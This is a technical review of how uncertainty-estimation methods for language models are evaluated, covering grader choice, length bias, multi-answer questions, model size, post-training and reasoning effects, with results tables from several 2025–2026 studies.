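One short answer and one long answer are correct, so word count is useless as an uncertainty score, with a true AUROC of 0.5. But ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts only "Canberra" as correct. Word count ranks both long answers as riskier than "Canberra" and ties "Canberra" with "Toronto", so its measured AUROC is $2.5/3=0.83$.

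A perfect method might give both wrong answers a score of 0.9 and both right ones 0.1, for a true AUROC of 1. With this grader, its measured AUROC is 0.83, the same as for counting words, because it gives the Lima answer the same score as "Canberra".

MSP also tends to rate long answers as riskier, so a grader that penalizes them gives it credit that it hasn't earned.

### Word overlap, learned metrics and model judges

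Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models and four question datasets. The models answered each question in one brief but complete sentence. The researchers graded each answer with seven correctness functions of three kinds: word-overlap metrics, learned metrics that compare vector representations of two texts, and model judges (AlignScore and a prompted Qwen2.5-72B).

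The ranking of methods changed with the grader, and sequence probability, perplexity and probes moved the most. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with uncertainty methods under most word-overlap and learned metrics, but ranked last under the model judges.

To find out which grading methods to trust, the researchers had four people grade each of 450 answers. The model judges agreed most with these people, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that measures only recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. Recall doesn't fall when an answer gets longer, but a model could raise its score by listing several guesses. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the prompted judge, and the four people compared the answers with the reference instead of checking the facts.

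Length bias doesn't explain all of MSP's success, since plain likelihood also beat its length-averaged version when Aichberger and colleagues used a model judge.

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing the grader that most favors it. The table shows how often some of the methods they tested ranked in the top three on question answering, first with results averaged over several model judges and then with the most favorable grader.

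| Method | Average of model judges | Most favorable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| Likelihood of the greedy answer (ranks as MSP does) | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token log-probability | 13% | 50% |

The three likelihood baselines gain the most among the 14 methods tested. Three of the four researchers had previously proposed the likelihood of the greedy answer as an uncertainty score, so they had no obvious reason to make it look fragile. Answer length still ranked in the top three in 31% of cases when models judged the answers, unlike in the tests by Santilli and colleagues. Long answers may really be wrong more often on some datasets, so a method that uses length would deserve credit there.

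Model judges also make errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with one judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC could reach 0.04, which gives a two-standard-deviation margin of about 0.08 either way. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Methods graded by the same judge share part of this error, so the difference between two methods' AUROCs should vary less than either AUROC does.

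Judges also did badly on COLLIE, a dataset of writing tasks with exact constraints that a program can check. A text can meet the constraints without resembling the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, gave grades that ranked the uncertainty methods in an order that correlated with the ranking from the program's grades.

### How the results are summarized

Ielanskyi and colleagues combine their experiments with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Two methods play a game on each pairing of model and dataset, and the one with the better result wins. A method with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

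$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}},$$

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Elo can combine studies that share only some of their methods, which mean rank can't do easily. Like mean rank, though, it ignores the size of each win, so a high rating may reflect many tiny leads. The ratings also differed between question answering, constrained writing and code, and no method was best throughout.

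### Cut-offs, prompts and missing baselines

AUROC needs each answer graded as correct or incorrect, but word-overlap and learned metrics return a number, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Santilli and colleagues list earlier papers that set it at 0.5 for ROUGE-L, 0.3 for another word-overlap score and 0.9 for a learned metric. The cut-off that agreed best with human judgments varied between datasets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were.

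In the example above, lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would correctly accept the Lima answer. But suppose the reference for Turkey were "The capital of Turkey is Ankara". The Istanbul answer would match five of the six words and score 0.83, so the grader would wrongly accept it even at a cut-off of 0.5. PRR needs no cut-off, but any length bias in the grade still affects it.

Verbalized confidence distorts the ranking in a different way when the prompt that asks for confidence also changes the model's accuracy, as happened in LM-Polygraph. AUROC doesn't capture that change in accuracy, though users would care about it. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a withheld answer a penalty of 0.3. System A gets 90 of 100 questions right, but its uncertainty score is random, so it does best to answer everything, for a total penalty of 10. System B gets only 50 right, but its score separates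 right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so it withholds the 50 wrong ones, for a total penalty of 15. A serves the user better, even though its AUROC is 0.5 and B's is 1.

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, therefore propose scoring the answer and its uncertainty together, averaging this kind of penalty over many possible penalties for withholding an answer. In one version of their measure, for questions with unlimited possible answers, the penalty is $u^2$ for a right answer with uncertainty $u$ and $1+(1-u)^2$ for a wrong one. Because the measure rewards accuracy, ranking and calibration at once, it suits a choice between finished systems but can't isolate which uncertainty method is better. To compare uncertainty methods, a study should fix the answer first and ask for the confidence in a second turn.

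The ranking also depends on which methods a study includes. A new method can rank first among many only because the study left out a score that would have beaten it. Several papers on semantic entropy left out single-answer likelihood. Ielanskyi and colleagues found simple scores competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering.

### Questions with several right answers

Even a perfect grader can leave a weakness undetected if every question has one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested questions with several. One asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*. Searching English Wikipedia for passages that support each answer, they counted 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, and so set the target distribution $p^*$ at 0.67 and 0.33. They measure a model's real ignorance by the distance between this target and the model's distribution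 $p$ over meanings:

$$\text{KL}(p^*\|p)=\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}.$$

If only one answer $y^*$ is right, the distance reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$, so it grows as the model puts more probability on other answers. If no answer has a probability above 0.4, for instance, the distance is at least $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. High entropy therefore guarantees a large distance. The distance can also be large when entropy is low, because the model may be confidently wrong, but this is rare if the model performs well on average.

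When a question has several right answers, entropy no longer indicates a model's distance from the target. A model that gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33 matches the target exactly, so its distance is 0, but its entropy is 0.63. Suppose another model has the same split on the birthplace of the actor Judi Dench, with only 0.33 on the right answer, Yorkshire. Its entropy is also 0.63, but its distance is 1.11. No formula that uses only the model's distribution over answers can distinguish the two cases.

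The researchers compared seven methods on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They took the single-answer questions from TriviaQA. For questions with more than one answer, they added target distributions to 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The table shows how often six of the methods correctly order two questions by distance, averaged over the models. As with AUROC, random guessing would score 0.5.

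| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA with targets | AmbigQA with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| MSP | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Every family of methods drops towards chance: likelihood scores, sampling-based methods, probes and ensembles (groups of models whose disagreement serves as the score). The best method on TriviaQA is the worst on MAQA. The evidence for the probes is only experimental, because the proofs don't cover them. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores were worse than chance, so high entropy tended to mean the model knew the range of answers well.

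However, this test doesn't measure whether the answer is right. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.06 but a distance of 0.89 from the target, so its low uncertainty counts as a failure. A user who wanted one princess would still get a correct answer. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that no one has shown that an ideal model would name answers as often as Wikipedia supports them. They got similar results for the one model they checked when they set the targets from two other text collections, but both rest on the same assumption.

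Other evidence suggests that the weakness isn't confined to this measure. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) found that AUROC was also lower on multi-answer questions than on single-answer ones. The drop was much larger on their dataset than on AmbigQA, where most questions call for one answer even if the wording is ambiguous.

### Tests with exact probabilities

A real event happens or doesn't, so its outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability for it. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which the exact probability can be calculated. The simulations cover peer review, company defaults and an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret.

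In the audit, the worker files a report under a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time it replaces one letter with a secret one. The auditor knows only that the secret letter is one of $m$ candidates. If the letter in the relevant position is among them, the probability of a leak is

$$\frac{1}{1+m/26}=\frac{26}{26+m},$$

because a leak always puts a candidate there, while chance does so $m$ times in 26. With four candidates it is 0.87. The models don't know the position and have to infer the rule from solved examples.

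Sixteen models reported probabilities after seeing 25 solved examples. Measured by average KL divergence, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true values in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds.

A constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be far from the true probabilities. In the simulation's peer-review world, where 24.1% of papers are accepted, always forecasting 24.1% gives a KL divergence of 0.36, calculated from the benchmark's published entropies. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.20 with no solved examples and 0.41 with fifty, which is worse than the constant forecast. The effect of adding examples varied a lot between worlds and runs.

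Calibration estimates can also show an error when the forecast probabilities are exactly right. A measure that checks calibration within subgroups, for example, gave a positive error for the true probabilities. ECE has the same problem. If a bin holds 20 answers that each have an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points. With 500 answers, the typical difference is about 1.4 points.

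Dai and colleagues tested only probabilities that the models reported directly, so their results apply to stated confidence and calibration measures but do not show how MSP, semantic entropy or probes rank.

### What to check in a published ranking

- Find out what graded the answers and whether people checked a sample of those grades on the same task. A ranking that holds under two unrelated graders is much more convincing.
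- Check whether the judge is also the model under test or part of an uncertainty method. Shared mistakes can inflate that method's score.
- Look for answer length as a baseline. If it comes close to the winner, look for results within groups of similar length.
- If the grader needs a cut-off, look for results at several values.
- Compare the models' accuracy across methods. If it differs, the methods ranked different answers.
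- Look for MSP and perplexity as separate entries, computed on those same answers.
- Compare the winner's lead with the error margin, including variation between judges. A lead of 0.02 on one dataset with one judge is weak evidence.
- Check which property the study measured. *The Origins of Stochasticity* lists ranking as the only kind of evaluation for most sampling-based methods, which leaves their calibration open.
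- Read a few of the questions. If each has one right answer, the ranking may not apply to requests for advice, recommendations or examples.

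## Effects of model size and post-training

Most of the results so far come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and many come from base models. Deployed models are usually larger and have gone through post-training. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The answers are letters, so grading doesn't depend on how an answer is worded.

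The researchers gave every model the same prompt, with instructions to write a short step-by-step analysis, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to hedge its wording if it was unsure. They computed three scores from each response. The first is the length-averaged token score, which ranks answers as perplexity does. The second is the stated confidence. For the third, Llama 4 Maverick rated how certain the response sounded with that number removed.

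The researchers dropped responses that their software could not parse, an average of 17% per model and up to 5,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Those responses probably aren't a random sample, so small differences between models mean little.

### The Qwen3 models by size

The effect of model size is easiest to see in the Qwen3 family because its models were trained similarly. The table shows results for the post-trained versions with reasoning mode off.

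| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, tokens | ECE, stated | ECE, hedging | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, stated | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| 1.7B | 0.399 | 0.539 | 0.499 | 0.337 | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.778 |
| 4B | 0.529 | 0.418 | 0.370 | 0.328 | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.743 |
| 8B | 0.587 | 0.363 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
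| 14B | 0.632 | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| 32B | 0.697 | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |

Judged hedging has the best AUROC at every size, and across all 80 models it beat the second-best method by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE. But its AUROC is highest on the two smallest models. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of how confident they were. The judge rated these responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so on small models the uncertainty score partly detects failures to follow the prompt.

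Judged hedging mostly loses its lead over stated numerical confidence on stronger models. Both have an AUROC of 0.748 on GPT-4.1, and stated confidence does better on DeepSeek's reasoning model (0.776 against 0.741) and Grok 3 (0.790 against 0.774). An average over 80 models, many of them small, is therefore weak evidence for preferring hedging on a large model.

### Why the token score does badly here

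The token score averages over the whole response, most of which is unrelated to whether the letter is right. Labels such as "Explanation:" and "Answer:" are almost certain once the model is following the format. The letter also gets a probability close to 1, because the analysis before it has usually already indicated an option. Any uncertainty about the answer appears in a few tokens of the analysis, and averaging dilutes it, as in other long texts.

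A fairer test of likelihood on multiple choice would have the model answer without writing out its reasoning first, and use the probability of the answer letter. That score did well on MMLU in LM-Polygraph, but the 80-model survey doesn't include it. The survey's results are evidence against one way of using token probabilities on worked answers, but they provide little evidence about MSP on short answers.

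### Whether larger models report less uncertainty

Claims that larger models have lower uncertainty scores often appear alongside claims that they are better calibrated and that their scores better separate wrong answers from correct ones, but none of these claims implies the others.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* reports that larger open models had lower uncertainty scores across the methods tested, and calls this an empirical scaling law. The comparison covers only two pairs of small models, one from Qwen3 and one from Llama 3.2. Two sizes per family can show whether uncertainty rises or falls with model size, but they are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

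The figures from Tao and colleagues allow a check over a wider range, because a model's mean confidence $\bar c$ can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE:

$$|\bar c-\text{acc}|\leq\text{ECE}.$$

In a supplementary test, the researchers drew ten more responses per question from the Qwen3 models and used the share that matched the original answer letter as the confidence score. The 0.6B model had an accuracy of 0.248 and an ECE of 0.334, while the 32B model had an accuracy of 0.697 and an ECE of 0.082. Because ECE is at least as large as the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, mean agreement was higher for the 32B model (at least 0.61) than for the 0.6B model (at most 0.58).

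Stated confidence, by contrast, appears to vary little with model size. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). That sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 for every post-trained Qwen3 model from 0.6B to 235B with reasoning mode off, even though the smallest model got only a quarter of its answers right.

### Better calibration through higher accuracy

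*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, August 2026) found the same pattern. Shen asked eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a confidence. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets.

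From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 33.7% to 91.8%, and ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more.

If a model reports 90% confidence in every answer but only 40% of its answers are correct, its ECE is 0.50. If a larger version reports the same confidence and 90% of its answers are correct, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is still 0.5, the same as the smaller model's.

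A model that is well calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on a harder one. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.043 on ARC-Challenge, where it answered 87.9% of questions correctly, and 0.211 on TruthfulQA, where it answered 69.2% correctly.

The poor calibration of small models is fairly easy to repair, but one popular method can't do it. Temperature scaling replaces a confidence $c$ with

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

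where $T$ is a positive number fitted on graded answers. If $c$ is above one half, the logarithm is positive, so $\hat c$ stays above one half however large $T$ becomes. A confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.505 at $T=100$. For a model that always states more than 50% and gets 22.4% right, as Qwen2.5-0.5B did on TruthfulQA, the ECE can't fall below 0.276. Shen measured 0.283.

Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm by a fitted slope and adds a fitted constant, which can move confidence below one half. Fitted on 200 graded questions, it cut that model's ECE to 0.060. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered the 0.5B model's ECE to 0.022, slightly below the 14B model's 0.033 after the same scaling. The 0.5B model's AUROC remained 0.522, and its scaled confidence was close to its average accuracy on almost every question.

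### Comparisons at equal accuracy

If larger models look better calibrated only because they are more accurate, the advantage should vanish when accuracy is held constant. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tried this in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, published in May. They measured the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2,$$

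where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 contributes 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score rewards both calibration and ranking, but it also depends on accuracy. The model that always says "90%" has a Brier score of 0.49 when it gets 40% right and 0.09 when it gets 90% right.

The confidences came from probes on three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the Brier scores of the probes that read the state after the answer improved with model size, from 0.423 to 0.387 to 0.265, while accuracy rose from 36.6% to 52.6% to 68.0%. A second comparison used only the 780 questions that all three models answered correctly and the 656 that all three answered incorrectly. Every model's accuracy was therefore 54.3%, and the Brier score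 worsened with model size.

That is weak evidence about size in general, because the models come from three families and the largest has only 6 billion more parameters than the smallest. Hager and colleagues note that the filter probably leaves the most extreme questions, those that are easy for all the models or that none can answer. The probes also complicate the comparison, because they were trained on easy questions, and a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes on these for its probe to learn from.

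Tao and colleagues' data on stated confidence allow a rough version of the test. Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 70B all got 60% or 61% of MMLU-Pro right. Their ECEs were 0.347, 0.309 and 0.282, so the larger models were better calibrated at equal accuracy. However, their AUROCs worsened with size, from 0.678 to 0.651 and 0.638. The models also come from different families. Calibration error does fall with size on ordinary test sets, but most of the fall seems to come from higher accuracy, and the two tests give conflicting results about the rest.

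### Ranking errors

Larger models rank their errors better with some methods but not others. Among the Qwen3 models without reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence rises from 0.526 at 0.6B to about 0.70 at 4B and then stays there, while judged hedging gets worse with size. Agreement among ten extra samples improves the most, from 0.628 at 0.6B to 0.735 at 4B and 0.817 at 32B. It is no better than judged hedging at 0.6B, but at 32B it beats every single-response score by more than 0.11.

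In other families, AUROC does not always rise with model size. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and 405B, the AUROC of stated confidence rises from 0.599 to 0.638 and 0.712, and that of the token score from 0.539 to 0.565 and 0.615. In the GPT-4.1 family, however, the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini has a higher AUROC than the full model on both scores. In Shen's study, models below 2 billion parameters performed close to chance, and the best results were only 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509.

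A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. With judged hedging, it ranked errors better than the ordinary 32B model (0.748 against 0.705). Tao and colleagues write that it was also better calibrated, but their table shows this only with reasoning mode on. Quantization, which stores parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, changed most results by less than 5%.

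*SELFDOUBT*, by Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), shows a clearer rise in tests of models that reason before they answer. Their own score combines stated confidence with the balance of hedging and checking phrases in the reasoning. The table gives AUROCs for the four open models, averaged over MMLU-Pro, graduate-level science questions and a set of varied reasoning tasks. Semantic entropy used ten samples.

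| Model | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Length of reasoning | SELFDOUBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.646 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.630 | 0.788 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.673 | 0.791 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.838 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.841 |

Stated confidence improves with model size, by 0.08 within the Qwen3 family and by 0.06 within GPT OSS, OpenAI's open models. Semantic entropy barely changes. It scores 0.08 higher than stated confidence on the smallest model and 0.07 lower on the largest, so a ranking of methods on a 4B model can be wrong for a 120B model. The SELFDOUBT score also improves, but on the 120B model it adds almost nothing to stated confidence.

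These figures are sensitive to the set-up. On MMLU-Pro, Pandey and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.639 from the stated confidence of Qwen3 4B, whereas Tao and colleagues got 0.783 from the same model in reasoning mode. The prompts differed, and the smaller test had only 225 usable answers from this model. For Qwen3 14B, the two studies' results were nearly identical, at 0.747 and 0.750.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, January 2026), the broadest test across methods, found smaller gains from model size. It applied ten confidence methods to eleven models, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. It mainly tested whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of a prompt or answer changes, and shifts when the meaning of an answer changes. Those properties improved only mildly with size, and the trend often differed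 between methods and model families. ECE, Brier score and AUROC mostly improved too, but less than earlier work would suggest.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues attribute the weaker trend to the choice of methods, since earlier studies often looked only at token likelihood or stated confidence. This is plausible for calibration, because a probe fitted to a model's observed errors already reflects the model's accuracy, so its calibration has less room to improve when accuracy rises.

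### Base and post-trained versions

In early studies, post-training harmed calibration. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on human preferences had badly calibrated token probabilities, although adjusting the temperature largely corrected this. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, but the match was much worse after post-training.

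Tao and colleagues state the opposite, that post-training improved both calibration and ranking for all three of their methods, but their table doesn't support this for token probabilities. In each cell below, the first number is for the base version of a Qwen3 model and the second is for the post-trained version.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, tokens | AUROC, tokens | ECE, stated | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
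| 0.6B | 0.275 / 0.248 | 0.546 / 0.579 | 0.575 / 0.570 | 0.711 / 0.663 | 0.501 / 0.526 |
| 1.7B | 0.374 / 0.399 | 0.435 / 0.539 | 0.560 / 0.616 | 0.539 / 0.499 | 0.538 / 0.584 |
| 4B | 0.526 / 0.529 | 0.324 / 0.418 | 0.573 / 0.654 | 0.403 / 0.370 | 0.643 / 0.691 |
| 8B | 0.556 / 0.587 | 0.310 / 0.363 | 0.565 / 0.572 | 0.359 / 0.320 | 0.660 / 0.712 |
| 14B | 0.593 / 0.632 | 0.270 / 0.292 | 0.595 / 0.700 | 0.335 / 0.266 | 0.624 / 0.704 |
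| 30B-A3B | 0.604 / 0.662 | 0.253 / 0.269 | 0.558 / 0.733 | 0.324 / 0.264 | 0.637 / 0.733 |

The calibration of token probabilities worsened in all six pairs, as the early reports would predict, but their ranking improved in five. Stated confidence improved on both measures in every pair, while judged hedging hardly changed on average.

The effect is clearest in the 4B pair because its accuracy stayed at 53%. Assuming the model is overconfident in every bin, its average token confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.95. Post-training raised the model's confidence in its wording without improving its accuracy. This increases ECE but need not worsen the ranking of answers by confidence, which is also why temperature adjustment could correct so much of the calibration error in 2022.

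The studies also measured different probabilities. The early multiple-choice tests used the probability of the answer option, which is a natural estimate of the chance that the option is right. Tao and colleagues used the average token probability over a worked response, which is high for any fluent text. Even their base models have token ECEs of 0.25 or more, so this score was a poor estimate of the probability of being correct both before and after post-training.

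For post-trained models, the old warning still applies to raw token probabilities shown as percentages, but it is not a reason to reject using those probabilities to decide which answers to check.

### Reasoning mode

Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. The table averages Tao and colleagues' results for the eight post-trained models they ran both ways. Mean accuracy was 56% with reasoning off and 77% with it on.

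| Score | ECE, off | ECE, on | AUROC, off | AUROC, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Stated confidence | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Judged hedging | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With reasoning, accuracy rose by 14 to 30 points on every model, although Tao and colleagues describe reasoning as improving uncertainty estimates without needing higher accuracy. Some of that gain may come from dropped responses, because reasoning models more often ran out of tokens before answering, probably on hard questions.

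Comparing two models with nearly the same accuracy helps separate the effects of reasoning from those of accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning got 69.5% right, and Qwen3 32B without it got 69.7%. The small reasoning model was no better calibrated. Its ECE was 0.249 for stated confidence, against 0.228 for the 32B model, and 0.224 against 0.149 for the token score. But its token score ranked errors much better, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.688, and its judged hedging also did better, at 0.764 against 0.705. In this comparison, the gain in calibration seems to come from higher accuracy, which doesn't seem to explain the gain in ranking.

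With reasoning on, the token score has the highest AUROC of the three on five of the eight models, so the survey's general preference for judged hedging doesn't hold there. It is unclear why an average that works poorly on a short analysis works well after long reasoning. If the average includes the reasoning, it may reflect how often the model hesitated or changed direction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* found that MSP ranked lower when models reasoned, but it compared MSP with agreement between samples, which the table above leaves out.

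Abbasli and colleagues also conclude that models that reason step by step tend to be better calibrated. A reasoning model's confidence can still be a poor guide to which of its answers are correct. In the survey, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got 91.5% of its parsed answers right, but its AUROCs were only 0.578 for stated confidence and 0.601 for judged hedging.

### Knowledge and reasoning subjects

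The survey also split MMLU-Pro by subject. Averaged over the 80 models, the AUROC of judged hedging was more than 10% higher for mathematics, biology, health and physics than for law, philosophy, history and psychology. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for the other two scores. They suggest that structured problems make it easier for a model to form a consistent estimate of its chances of being correct. For instance, a model can tell that a calculation went wrong if the result matches none of the options, but it has no similar way to detect a false memory of a court case.

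The grouping is debatable because many biology and health questions test recall, so the result is better read as a difference between those eight subjects than as a general rule about reasoning. Results for reasoning models are less encouraging in expert fields, where recall matters a great deal.

### ConfidenceBench and newer models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests the stated confidence of more recent commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which were written for the benchmark and kept private so that models could not have trained on them. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter test exact calculation, and a quarter ask for a specific word from a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times.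 A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

Each Brier score partly reflects accuracy. A model with accuracy $a$ that always stated a confidence of $a$ would score $a(1-a)$, so the reduction below this value shows how much the model gained by varying its confidence from question to question. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

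| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | $a(1-a)$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.758 | 0.121 | 0.183 | 34% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.749 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 25% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.721 | 0.131 | 0.201 | 35% |
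| GPT-5 Nano | 0.705 | 0.133 | 0.208 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that both size and reasoning effort predict better calibration. Within each generation of Claude and Gemini, the larger model did have the lower Brier score, but it was also more accurate each time. In the GPT-5 family, the advantage of size disappears once accuracy is taken into account, and Mini and Nano beat the low-effort GPT-5 even on the raw score. More reasoning effort helped up to the standard setting and not beyond it. With 200 questions and three runs, a difference of 0.02 between settings is small anyway. The same paper cites AbstentionBench, a test of unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer.

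The best of these models vary their stated confidence, unlike the small models Shen tested. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its accuracy rose steadily with its stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the newest models tested and the worst calibrated, stated either about 25% or more than 80%, with little relation to whether it was right.

Models can vary their confidence more easily on this benchmark because some questions are plainly unanswerable and others are routine arithmetic. Strong models stated 25% confidence on the questions meant to be unanswerable but were right far more often than that, so the answer options must have contained clues. Many of the OpenAI models' refusals were over copyright in the book questions, and the benchmark scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

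Pandey and colleagues' tests of three commercial reasoning models also show large differences between developers. Averaged over their three datasets, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.69 for ten-sample semantic entropy, and 0.80 on Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 0.73. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, semantic entropy did better, with 0.73 compared with 0.59 for stated confidence. Checking whether such a model's stated confidence is useful takes a few hundred graded questions.

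## Trained estimators outside their training data

A few hundred graded answers are enough to train an estimator as well as to check one. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes on seven question datasets, tested them on new questions from the same datasets, and found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labelled answers. People will also use a deployed estimator on other kinds of questions, and published results disagree sharply about how well estimators work on those.

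### How the main estimators work

SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) passes a hidden state through a small neural network that predicts whether the answer is right. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a single output. Its input is the hidden state averaged over all the answer's tokens.

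Other estimators use attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. A model has many attention heads in every layer, each with its own weights. Lookback Lens computes one ratio per head. If $a$ is the average weight on the tokens of the prompt and $b$ the average weight on the tokens already written, the ratio is $a/(a+b)$, so averages of 0.03 and 0.01 give 0.75. A linear model then predicts correctness from all the ratios. The idea is that a model that attends mostly to its own output is making too little use of the question.

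UHead, described by Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, keeps the individual attention weights. For each token, it takes every head's attention to the previous few tokens, usually two to five, and the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for that position. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so using two previous tokens gives 2,048 attention weights per token. A small transformer with about 10 million parameters takes these numbers as input for the whole text and scores one claim at a time. UHead adds about 5% to the running time.

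*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) adapts Mahalanobis distance, which did little better than chance on most of LM-Polygraph's question-answering tasks. It measures the distance of every token instead of one average per answer, and computes the centre and covariance for each layer only from good answers. The resulting method, SATMD, averages the distances over an answer's tokens to get one number per layer, compresses these numbers to ten, and fits a linear regression on them to predict answer quality. SATRMD does the same with relative distances, and both have hybrid versions that add MSP.

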